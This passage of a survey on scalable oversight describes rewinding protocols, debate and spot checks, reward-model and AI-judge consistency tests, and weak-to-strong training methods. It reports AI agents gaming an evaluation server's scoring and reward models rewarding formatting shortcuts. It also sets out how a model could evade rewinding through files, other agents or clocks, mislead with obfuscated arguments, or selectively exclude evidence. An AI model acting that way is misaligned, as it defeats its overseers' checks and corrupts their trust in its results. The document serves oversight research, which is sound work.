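Guan, Kalai and colleagues use one model to get the effect of many separate copies in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026). The overseer saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state before asking another, so the model has no memory of the previous question.

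In outline, their protocol works as follows:

1. The model carries out the task and records every intermediate result, including its claimed answer to each human question. It encodes the record in such a way that two different records have encodings that differ in many places. It keeps the encoded record instead of sending it.
2. The overseer saves the model's state.
3. The overseer asks for selected parts of the encoded record, restoring the saved state before each request. These parts are enough to check, with a small chance of error, that the claimed conclusion follows from the claimed human answers.
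4. The overseer chooses some of the human questions at random, recovers the model's claimed answers from the record and compares them with real human judgments.

The encoding matters because the overseer reads only a tiny part of the record. The overseer would probably miss one false entry among a million in the original record, but that entry affects many places in the encoded one.

If the conclusion is false and the task is robust, more than a share ε of the claimed human answers must be wrong. The probability that t random checks all miss the wrong answers is at most:

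(1 − ε)ᵗ

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol's efficiency on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. A small image classifier stood in for the human judge. It received only six pixels of an image at a time and named the right digit for 59.4% of these views. The task was to decide whether the classifier named a particular digit for most of a large set of views. The researchers used 50 images and set the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion.

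The table shows median results. The last two columns compare the time taken with simply running the whole task.

| Views in the task | Judgments the overseer needed | Overseer's time | Model's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long | 4,809 times as long |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times as long | 117 times as long |
| About 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 times as long | 61 times as long |
| About 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times as long | 59 times as long |

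The number of judgments barely changed because the result was about equally robust at every size. The typical value of ε was about 0.31, for which the formula gives 77 checks at the required level of confidence. On small tasks, the overseer's time compares poorly with the time needed to run the whole task, which was almost zero because the researchers had stored the classifier's answers in advance. If each judgment came from a person, reducing millions of judgments to about 76 would matter far more than the extra computing.

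The experiment shows that the protocol can run with reasonable resources, but it provides little evidence about real oversight. The researchers selected images on which the result was robust. They also point out that, for a simple majority vote, the overseer could have estimated the result by sampling about 76 views, without any help from the model. The protocol becomes useful when the task processes the answers further or when earlier answers determine later questions, but the experiment included neither case.

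The protocol also fails if the model can store information somewhere that the overseer doesn't restore. An agent might write each question to a file, send it to another agent or leave it in an online document, then read it after the rewind. It might even be able to tell from a clock that the overseer has already asked something. The overseer must therefore save and restore everything the model can read or change, and block any outside connection that could carry a message. The estimates of the protocol's overhead also leave out the time it takes to save and restore a large model's state.

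Separate copies need the same precautions, because a shared folder or search history would let them coordinate their answers. How the overseer divides the questions also matters. In a common design with two copies, one answers every question and the other repeats one of them, chosen at random. If the first copy gives an inconsistent answer to only one question, the second will usually be asked a different one, and the inconsistency will go undetected. Guan and colleagues show how much this can weaken the guarantee. With 100 questions, a protocol that accepts a false claim at most a third of the time with rewinding may accept one up to 99.3% of the time in the two-copy design. An overseer who uses copies should therefore give each question to a fresh one.

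### Spot checks by people who make mistakes

The protocols so far assume that the judge carries out each check correctly. Zhang and colleagues ask what happens when the judge is a person who may misread a record or lose concentration. In their example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule written by a language model, which must meet a list of requirements, such as that no speaker appears in two sessions at once.

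Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates one. The organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. Each check has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the violated requirement. If the organiser makes each choice independently, the chance of missing it in all n checks is 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% after 58 checks and 4.8% after 59, so the organiser needs 59 checks to have at least a 95% chance of finding the violation.

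Going through the list once takes 20 checks instead of 59 random ones and is certain to find the violation. Random checks save work only when a false claim has to contain many errors, which is what robustness guarantees. If the schedule violated six of the 20 requirements, nine random checks would be enough.

Human error makes both kinds of mistake more likely. Let c be the probability that the organiser carries out a check correctly. In the worst case, every error lets a bad entry pass, so a false claim survives one check with probability 1 − c/20. An error can also make a correct entry look wrong, and one failed check is enough to reject the schedule. A good schedule may therefore survive n checks with probability as low as cⁿ, even if the model always supplies the right records.

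| Checks carried out correctly | Checks needed to limit false acceptance to 5% | Guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 59 | 94% |
| 99% | 60 | 55% |
| 90% | 66 | 0.1% |

An organiser who is right 90% of the time on each check needs only seven more checks than one who is always right, but the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a good schedule falls almost to zero. The true chance may be higher, because some mistakes do no harm. Making the review longer can't solve the problem, since every extra check gives a good schedule another chance to fail.

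It is better to make each check easier, for example by showing the records side by side. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a reviewer checking the product of two tables of numbers, who can either redo the whole multiplication or use a shortcut that catches a wrong product at least half the time. For the same total effort, five shortcut checks limit false acceptance to 3.3% and guarantee that a correct product passes 91% of the time. Redoing the multiplication limits it only to 6.2%, because a person is more likely to make a mistake in a long calculation. These figures come from assumptions about human reliability, and no people took part. With a less pessimistic assumption about the long calculation, the limit for redoing the multiplication falls to 3.4%, which would also meet the 5% target.

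Reviewers will want to follow up on suspicious answers, but the model can use its answers to steer them away from a problem. Zhang and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how often to use a random check, regardless of what the model writes. If half the questions are random checks, the perfect organiser needs 119 questions instead of 59 to keep the same guarantee, but can use the other half to pursue anything that looks wrong. Clarifying questions also use some of the reviewer's limited time, though their answers don't count as evidence.

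### Simulations with model reviewers

Zhang and colleagues also report tests in which one language model questioned another. In the protocol, which Sedoc and colleagues developed, the first model chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five short claims. The second model accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, and the exchange can last up to 12 turns. The researchers measured how often the second model accepted the original answer.

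GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions, and the researchers used 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder.

| Answering model and reviewer | Test | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
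| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the science questions, the first two reviewers accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro made too few mistakes for a reliable comparison. On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval didn't indicate that an answer was right. This was probably because it lacked the knowledge to recognise a weak claim.

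The results also seem to depend on how the test is run. With Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA Diamond, Zhang and colleagues report that the reviewer accepted 55% of the answers unchanged and that 93.5% of these were right. With the same models and test, Sedoc and colleagues report 77% and 84.2%.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the right answer but told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases. When Sonnet was also told that its reviewer was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, the number rose to 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes, a higher rate than for the deliberate falsehoods. But Sonnet made those mistakes on questions it found difficult, and Haiku probably found them difficult too.

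None of these tests used random checks from a complete list, so the mathematical guarantees don't apply to them. Each exchange also took place within a single session, so the results don't show how much separate copies would add.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination works only if the honest debater can name a faulty step. A dishonest debater may be able to prevent this by quickly producing a long argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent an impractical amount of time to find. Barnes and Christiano identified this problem, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

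A debater might make an argument with 1,000 steps, each of which looks reasonable. The opponent has good reason to think the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake. If the judge requires the opponent to identify a specific faulty step, the false argument wins. But if the judge accepts a general objection that there must be an error somewhere, a dishonest critic could use the same objection to defeat any long argument, including a sound one.

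Separate copies don't help if they all give the same plausible account of every step. Random checks don't help much either. If one step in 1,000 is bad, an overseer would need 2,995 independent checks for a 95% chance of finding it, even if the overseer could recognise the error on seeing it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their method to work that people could check in full, given enough time, and that both debaters can reproduce. The honest debater can then run the procedure and find the first difference. They leave open whether some method could cover work that has no such written version, which may include much of what a very capable model does. In 2025, the same three researchers proposed another form, prover-estimator debate, to try to avoid obfuscated arguments.

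Robustness is another solution, because it means a false conclusion requires so many false answers that an overseer can find one without knowing where to look. But it applies only to the human judgments in a task. Software has to verify the reasoning that connects those judgments, which it can do for an argument in ordinary language only after someone translates the argument into a formal one.

### Choosing among acceptable answers

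A model can also mislead without saying anything that anyone would call false. Suppose the caffeine review includes 20 studies, and experts are evenly divided on whether each one has a serious flaw. A debater could exclude the ten that found no benefit from caffeine and keep the ten that did. Half of the experts would support each decision, so a judge who checks the decisions one at a time will find nothing wrong.

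The random draw in the debate protocol deals with this case. A has to state a probability of about 0.5 for each study, and the draw then decides which ones to exclude, so A can't choose the verdicts that suit its conclusion.

A similar problem arises in the proofs by Chen and colleagues when later questions depend on earlier answers. The overseer's check on one layer of answers shows only that they follow from some set of earlier answers close to the real one. There may be many such sets, and the model could steer the result by choosing among them. To prevent this, the model must send a checksum of each layer at the start. This is a short code calculated from the answers, designed here so that two similar sets don't share a code. In every later round, the model must prove that the answers it is using match the original checksum.

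An overseer without this setup can apply the same idea less formally. One copy of the model writes the rule for excluding studies before anyone looks at their results. Separate copies then each apply the rule to one study with its results removed, and the overseer compares their decisions with those in the finished review. If the review excluded a study that a copy would keep, the exclusion needs an explanation. The model could still slant the rule, because it may already know which studies found a benefit.

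## Can consistency checks improve reward models and AI judges?

A model that reviews another model's work needs checking too, as Haiku's mistakes on the harder test showed. Such mistakes matter even more in a reward model, because another model is trained on its scores. If a certain format raises those scores, the model being trained will learn to use it whether or not its answers improve.

The same checks work for reward models and for AI judges, which are language models that many developers use to grade answers or pick the better of two.

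| Check | What the overseer does | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Shows answer B before answer A | The same answer wins |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question and both answers | The same answer wins |
| Cycles | Compares A with B, B with C, and A with C | The verdicts fit one ranking |
| Scores and choices | Has each answer graded alone, then compares the two directly | The answer with the higher grade wins |
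| Writing and approving | Asks a model to write an answer, then to judge it | The model approves what it wrote |

### Three comparisons and one scale

A reward model gives each answer a single number. Developers often train it with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that one answer beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

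Suppose a judge prefers A to B in 70% of repeated comparisons, and B to C in 70%, so the odds are 7 to 3 each time. Under this model the odds multiply along a chain, so A should beat C with odds of 49 to 9, a probability of 49/58, or about 0.84. If the judge prefers A to C only half the time, no rewards for A, B and C can reproduce all three rates, and the overseer has found this inconsistency without any human label.

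Training on these verdicts would still produce a reward model. If each of the three comparisons appears equally often, the best-fitting rewards predict 57%, 57% and 63%, all of which are wrong.

The failed check doesn't even prove that one of the verdicts is wrong. Suppose the judge ranks the answers, from best to worst, ABC 40% of the time, ACB 10%, CAB 20% and BCA 30%. Each ranking is consistent, but together they produce the 70%, 70% and 50% above. This could happen if the judge sometimes gives more weight to accuracy and sometimes to brevity. The mistake would then be assuming that one scale can describe its preferences.

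Recent evidence suggests that language models' preferences often don't fit a single scale. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a weaker rule than Bradley-Terry: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Every model broke the rule on every dataset, and random noise around a single ranking could not explain the violations. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), models compared pairs of short stories about moral violations, and their choices often didn't fit a single scale either. Collecting more verdicts from such a judge reduces the noise but won't make one reward scale fit.

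### Reward models that ignore the question

Paraphrase checks test whether a scorer ignores changes that don't matter. A scorer could pass them by ignoring the question, so an overseer also needs to test whether it responds to changes that do matter. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built an early test for this, called contrast instructions, in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard way of training a model against a reward model.

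They started with four datasets of responses that people had ranked, covering question answering, translation, summaries and paraphrases. They then used software to select pairs of instructions that were similar but not equivalent, with a similarity score between 0.75 and 0.9. In one pair, the first instruction asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). A reward model should score each response higher with its own instruction than with the other one.

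Reward models built on LLaMA-7B picked the right response for an instruction 53.6% of the time and the right instruction for a response 49.4% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Three of the researchers scored about 82% by voting on a sample of 100 examples. But the reward models scored 75.6% on the ordinary test, which compares better and worse responses to the same instruction. They had probably learned what good responses generally look like without learning to check whether a response answers the question.

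To see how this affects an assistant, Shen and colleagues trained two assistants on questions from the website Stack Exchange, one using an ordinary reward model and the other using a reward model trained on contrast examples. Human raters then assessed both assistants' answers.

| Reward model | Relevance | Usefulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Trained on contrast examples | 92.2% | 57.8% | 50.0% |

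The ordinary reward model produced a less useful assistant but not a noticeably less factual one. The two reward models also learned from different examples, so the experiment can't show that consistency itself caused the improvement.

More recent reward models fail simpler tests. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) makes 28 kinds of change to the questions and answers in RewardBench, a standard test set, such as paraphrasing them, adding typing errors or putting extra spaces around punctuation. Ten of the highest-scoring reward models lost accuracy, and some fell below the 50% that guessing would achieve.

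In the mathematics questions, every correct solution put its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one put it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%, because its high score had come partly from recognising the box.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently. The table compares this model with one trained in the ordinary way.

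| Type of question | Original text: ordinary | Original text: with penalty | Changed text: ordinary | Changed text: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from the original texts to the changed ones in all four groups. On safety questions, though, the penalised model was less accurate on both versions, and its drop was smaller because it started lower. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have no drop, so an overseer should look at accuracy on the changed text instead of the size of the drop. There is also some evidence that the penalty helps in practice, since a language model aligned with the penalised reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against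 one aligned with the original.

### How often judges contradict themselves

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 AI judges without human labels. Each judge compared six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. In a preliminary test, reversing the order produced conflicting verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for Llama 3 8B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

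The judges did worse when all six answers came from one model and so differed little in quality. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of these cases. People also gave conflicting verdicts on about a third of pairs. Some of this inconsistency may be harmless, because it hardly matters which of two almost equally good answers wins. But reinforcement learning constantly compares similar outputs from one model, so a judge that picks whichever comes first would add noise or bias to the training.

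Feng and colleagues suggest that judges apply different criteria to different pairs, as in the example of mixed rankings. When they had judges write their own grading criteria for a question, conflicts over order fell by 16.1% and violations of a single ranking fell by 11.0%.

Statisticians counted preference cycles long before AI judges existed. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the method to Kendall and Smith, who used it to test a judge's reliability in paired-comparison experiments. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, the cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

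An average cycle rate doesn't show which documents have the cycles. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle. On the worst document for Mistral Small 3.1, 30.4% of all groups of three summaries formed cycles, compared with an average of 25% for a judge choosing at random. Removing the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible did not reliably improve the overall ranking of the summaries. The check was more useful for finding documents on which the judge is unreliable.

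### Ties and coarse grades

The usual remedy for order effects is to ask for both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. But the judge may then rate A equal to B and B equal to C, yet prefer A to C. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that most inconsistencies in judges' rankings involved ties like these. It also found many conflicts between judges' grades and their direct choices.

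They traced the second problem to grading on a five-point scale. If a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of deserving 4 and a 40% chance of deserving 5, and another a 90% chance of 4 and a 10% chance of 3, it will report 4 for both. Averaging the possible grades by their probability gives 4.4 and 3.9 instead. Wang and colleagues used such averages on a 100-point scale. For direct comparisons, they added up the judge's probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie across the two orders and chose the outcome with the largest total. Neither method requires retraining the judge, but both need access to its probabilities.

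| Judge | Grades that conflict with choices: before | After | Groups of four answers with a ranking violation: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 11.7% | 2.8% |

Some of the original violations weren't mistakes. Suppose three answers deserve 4.0, 4.3 and 4.6, and a judge can't detect a difference smaller than 0.5. It will reasonably call the first two equal and the last two equal, but prefer the third to the first. Breaking ties removes this pattern even if the judge hasn't become better at evaluating answers. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 81.5%, but the researchers counted every tie as wrong, so guessing whenever there was a tie would also have raised accuracy.

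A training experiment gives better evidence. The researchers used each grading method to choose training examples for two small models, then had GPT-4o compare the results on 805 questions. With the new method, a Llama model's win rate rose from 20.9% to 24.2%, and a Qwen model's from 15.1% to 18.8%. Adjusting for answer length reduced the gains to 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points.

### Consistent judges can still be wrong

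In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score each response three times. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 92.3% of the time, but their correlations with the average scores of nine human annotators were only 0.275 and 0.340.

Consistency was more informative in the study by Feng and colleagues. Judges with fewer order and ranking conflicts tended to do better on two benchmarks with known answers, with rank correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9. As with the forecasters, part of this correlation probably reflects general ability. Tiwari's result also comes from the easiest check, repeating the same request, whereas swapping the order or comparing many answers gives a judge more chances to fail.

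### When a model approves its own work

The last check in the opening table compares a model's answers with its own judgments of them. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) call this generator-validator consistency in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. In their example from 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when they asked for 7 + 8, then said that "7 + 8 = 15" was false.

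A model that approved everything would pass a simple version of this test, so the researchers asked for a deliberately wrong answer half the time, which a consistent model had to reject. In other tasks, the model had to pick its own answer from two options in random order. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 averaged 76%, with 95% on trivia questions but only 62% on an arithmetic puzzle.

They then used the check to improve Alpaca-30B, an open model, without any labelled data:

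1. The model answers a set of questions and judges its own answers.
2. Software discards every case in which the answer and the judgment conflict.
3. The researchers train the model on the remaining answers and judgments.
4. The improved model produces new data, and the process repeats.

Three rounds raised consistency from 65.1% to 94.1%. Training on all the data without filtering gave 63.4%, so the gain came from the filter. The abstract reports average improvements of 16% in answer quality and 6.3% in judgment accuracy, but the introduction reports 14% and 8.5%.

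The filter can help if the model recognizes most of its own mistakes. Suppose it answers 70% of questions correctly, then approves 80% of its right answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it will approve 56 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so about 90% of the approved answers are right. But if it repeats its mistakes when judging and approves all 30 wrong answers, only 56 of the 86 approved answers, or 65%, are right, compared with 70% without the filter. The method therefore depends on the model making different mistakes when it writes and when it judges. A developer would need to establish this before using self-agreement to train a reward model without human labels.

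### The consistency dilemma

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found signs that models can approve their own work while repeating mistakes. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and myocardial infarction. In one of the 12 tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to solve its own version. In another, it gives an example of a concept, then judges whether the example is valid.

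Because guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others, the researchers adjusted the scores. If C is the observed rate of agreement and p is the rate expected by chance, the adjusted score is:

(C − p) / (1 − p)

Agreement of 75% on a yes-or-no test therefore becomes 0.5.

They compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes from a collection confirmed by clinicians. Models that agreed more with their own work repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for medical exam scores. In their statistical model, a 0.1 increase in self-consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. For a model that repeats 30% of the mistakes, that would mean repeating roughly 32%.

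The link was statistically significant (p = 0.036 after allowing for repeated measurements of the same models and concepts), but ten models are a small sample. The link also appeared only when comparing different models. Within a single model, self-consistency on a concept didn't predict whether the model would make mistakes about it, so an overseer couldn't use self-consistency scores to decide which of a model's medical answers to check.

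Much of the association depended on one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Many of the medical mistakes were similar, such as advice that is broadly right but leaves out when to seek urgent care. A model could therefore do badly on both simply because it accepts incomplete explanations. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that they could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. The study is observational, so it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes, although training a model to agree with itself can do harm in other ways.

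This result is compatible with the high correlations that Feng and colleagues found. The order of two answers has nothing to do with their quality, so a judge that changes its verdict with the order must be responding to something irrelevant. A model that rejects its own work, however, may have detected a real mistake. An overseer should therefore count order-dependent verdicts against a judge, but shouldn't automatically count self-rejection against it.

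### Contradiction detection as a reward

The checks described so far test or filter a scorer's output, but a contradiction detector can also provide the reward itself. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted language models to play people in conversation so that developers could, for example, train a tutor or counsellor on simulated students and patients. Models often drop such roles, as when a simulated patient with depression becomes cheerful after a few lines of advice.

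The researchers used a larger Llama model as the detector and defined three measures. The first compares each line with the description of the character. The second compares it with everything the character has said before. The third uses the conversation to answer questions about the character and checks whether the answers still match the description. For a conversation of T lines, the second measure is:

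1/(T − 1) × Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ)

Here the sum covers every line rₜ after the first, and J is 1 if that line is consistent with an earlier line rᵢ and 0 if it isn't. Taking the minimum gives a line 0 if it contradicts any earlier line. If two lines in a ten-line conversation contradict something earlier, the score is 7/9, or 0.78.

Training used the first measure, which took less compute and matched human ratings well. After each line, Llama 3.1 8B received a reward based on whether the line fitted the character, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model to increase that reward. Nobody had to label the training conversations.

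| Role | Increase in consistency with the character | Detector's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Partner in open conversation | 58.5% | 75% |
| Student | 20.6% | 90% |
| Patient | 37.6% | 88% |

The increases are relative to the original model. The trained model also beat versions that learned from fixed examples, and it stayed in character in longer conversations. For comparison, human raters agreed with each other 71% to 75% of the time on these three roles.

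The main test used the same measure as the training, so an increase is unsurprising. A simulated patient that said "I feel anxious" in every line would score perfectly without being realistic. People also rated ten conversations, and the researchers report that these ratings supported the result, but ten is too few to rule out such shortcuts. The researchers acknowledge that the reward may also penalise reasonable changes. For example, a patient could lose reward because their mood slowly improves after good advice.

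The choice of measure affects which shortcuts the model can take. When the detector compares each line with the model's own earlier lines, the model can avoid contradictions by saying very little. A check against a fixed description of the character is harder to evade because the model can't change the description.

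## Can consistency replace missing labels when weak supervisors train stronger models?

The developers in the persona experiment could check the model against a written description of each character. For many tasks, developers have only labels from a supervisor that knows less than the model, and for some they have no labels. Several methods therefore train the model partly or entirely on its own answers, using some form of agreement among those answers to decide which ones to trust.

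### A weak teacher and a strong student

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a small model teach a large one, to imitate people supervising a model more capable than themselves. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeat the experiment with open models. It has three steps:

1. The researchers train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
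2. The supervisor labels new questions, and a large model, the student, trains on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. A second copy of the large model trains on correct labels, which shows how well the student could have done.

The result is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

GPT-2, the supervisor, answered 64.7% of a set of science questions correctly. Qwen-14B, the student, answered 77.9% correctly, and the copy trained on correct labels answered 93.4%. The student recovered 13.2 of a possible 28.7 points, or 46%. It outperformed its supervisor because it already contained a lot of scientific knowledge, and even flawed labels were enough to specify the task.

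The student may still copy some of the supervisor's mistakes. To reduce this, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which lets the student hold on to its own confident answers. The student trains towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

The weight α is usually 0.5. Suppose the supervisor gives a claim a 0.3 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.9. The student's answer rounds to 1, so the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Training toward this target makes the student less confident, but it still rates the claim as more likely true than false. The weak label alone would have pulled its estimate down to 0.3.

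A logical check would compare the student's answers to different questions, but the confidence loss is computed on one question at a time. A student that confidently called both a statement and its denial true would have both answers reinforced. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the student's answer is correct, so the target in the example is 0.65 whether the claim is true or false.

Lang and colleagues tried a more selective method, training a classifier to predict whether the student could answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability was at least 80%, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise, it trained on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table gives the share of the gap that each method recovered.

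| Supervisor and task | Weak labels alone | With the confidence loss | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, science questions | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2, yes-or-no reading questions | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2, commonsense reading questions | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B, science questions | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B, yes-or-no reading questions | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B, commonsense reading questions | 21% | 21% | 45% |

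The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases, but it left the student less accurate than its supervisor on the yes-or-no questions with GPT-2. Selective labels did best in every case, but the classifier had learned from another dataset with known answers, so the method still needs ground truth.

Agreement among several weak supervisors can also help sort labels. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to score individual steps of reasoning about biology. Several automatic labellers mark each step as right or wrong. The researchers sort the steps into four groups, according to whether the labellers agree on the step itself and whether they tend to agree on the 20 most similar steps. They aim to train on equal numbers of steps from each group, because the steps that every labeller agrees on are often trivially easy. The labellers saw the correct final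 answer, so this method also uses some ground truth.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people spent seven days improving four published methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small Qwen models on a chat dataset. Nine Claude agents then recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work. The agents could submit their results to an evaluation server, and Anthropic acknowledges that they gamed the scoring in ways it had not expected. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains disappeared in production.

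### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues had tried a more logical approach in 2022. Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, looks for a signal of truth in a model's internal states without using labels. The software presents each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's internal activations both times. It subtracts the average activation of each group so that the last word alone gives little away. It then fits a probe, a simple linear classifier that turns each activation into a probability. The probe minimises this loss:

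(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term applies the negation relation. A probe could satisfy this term by always answering 0.5, so the second term requires one of the two probabilities to be close to zero.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
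| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss but opposite verdicts, so the loss does not show which end of the method's scale means "true". Researchers usually report whichever direction scores better, but they can only identify it by using known answers.

A more serious problem, which Farquhar and colleagues raised in 2023, is that properties other than truth can also minimise the loss. Suppose every prompt mentions a professor's opinion. A probe could give 1 to the answer the professor favours and 0 to the other, whichever was true. Its loss would be zero on every claim, the same as for a probe that tracked the truth perfectly. A probe that tracked any other property holding for just one of the two answers would also have zero loss. The loss doesn't distinguish between these properties, so the probe tends to find whichever is most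 prominent in the model's activations. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) recount in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that CCS could easily pick out a character's opinion, or the presence of irrelevant extra text, instead of correctness.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, address this problem by also using what the model understands about the task. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, and searches for a good set of labels for a whole dataset. It scores a set of labels D as follows:

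U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of inconsistent pairs

The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the model can confidently predict each example's label from the other examples and their labels.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, only four of the 16 possible labellings remain. Two of them are odd mixtures, such as favouring both honesty and cheating, so their labels are hard to predict from one another. Of the other two, one favours honesty and correct code, and the other favours lying and cheating. Both are logically consistent, but the model assigns a higher probability to the first because it has learned what "harmless"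 means from its training text.

Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, strongly favouring unlabelled ones that have a logical connection to those already labelled. It sometimes returns to an old example, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
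3. It gives the example the label that the model finds most likely in view of all the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent combination for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. It keeps the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T falls over time.

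The last step, borrowed from a technique called simulated annealing, stops the search from getting stuck early. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first iteration and about a 2% chance at the thousandth.

The repair in step 4 matters more than the penalty in the formula. Since α starts at 50, a fall in one label's probability from 90% to 86% lowers the score by about 2.3, more than the penalty for a contradictory pair. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions. The algorithm also repairs contradictions before it scores the labels, so adding a correct label can lead it to fix wrong ones that would otherwise have counted against the new label.

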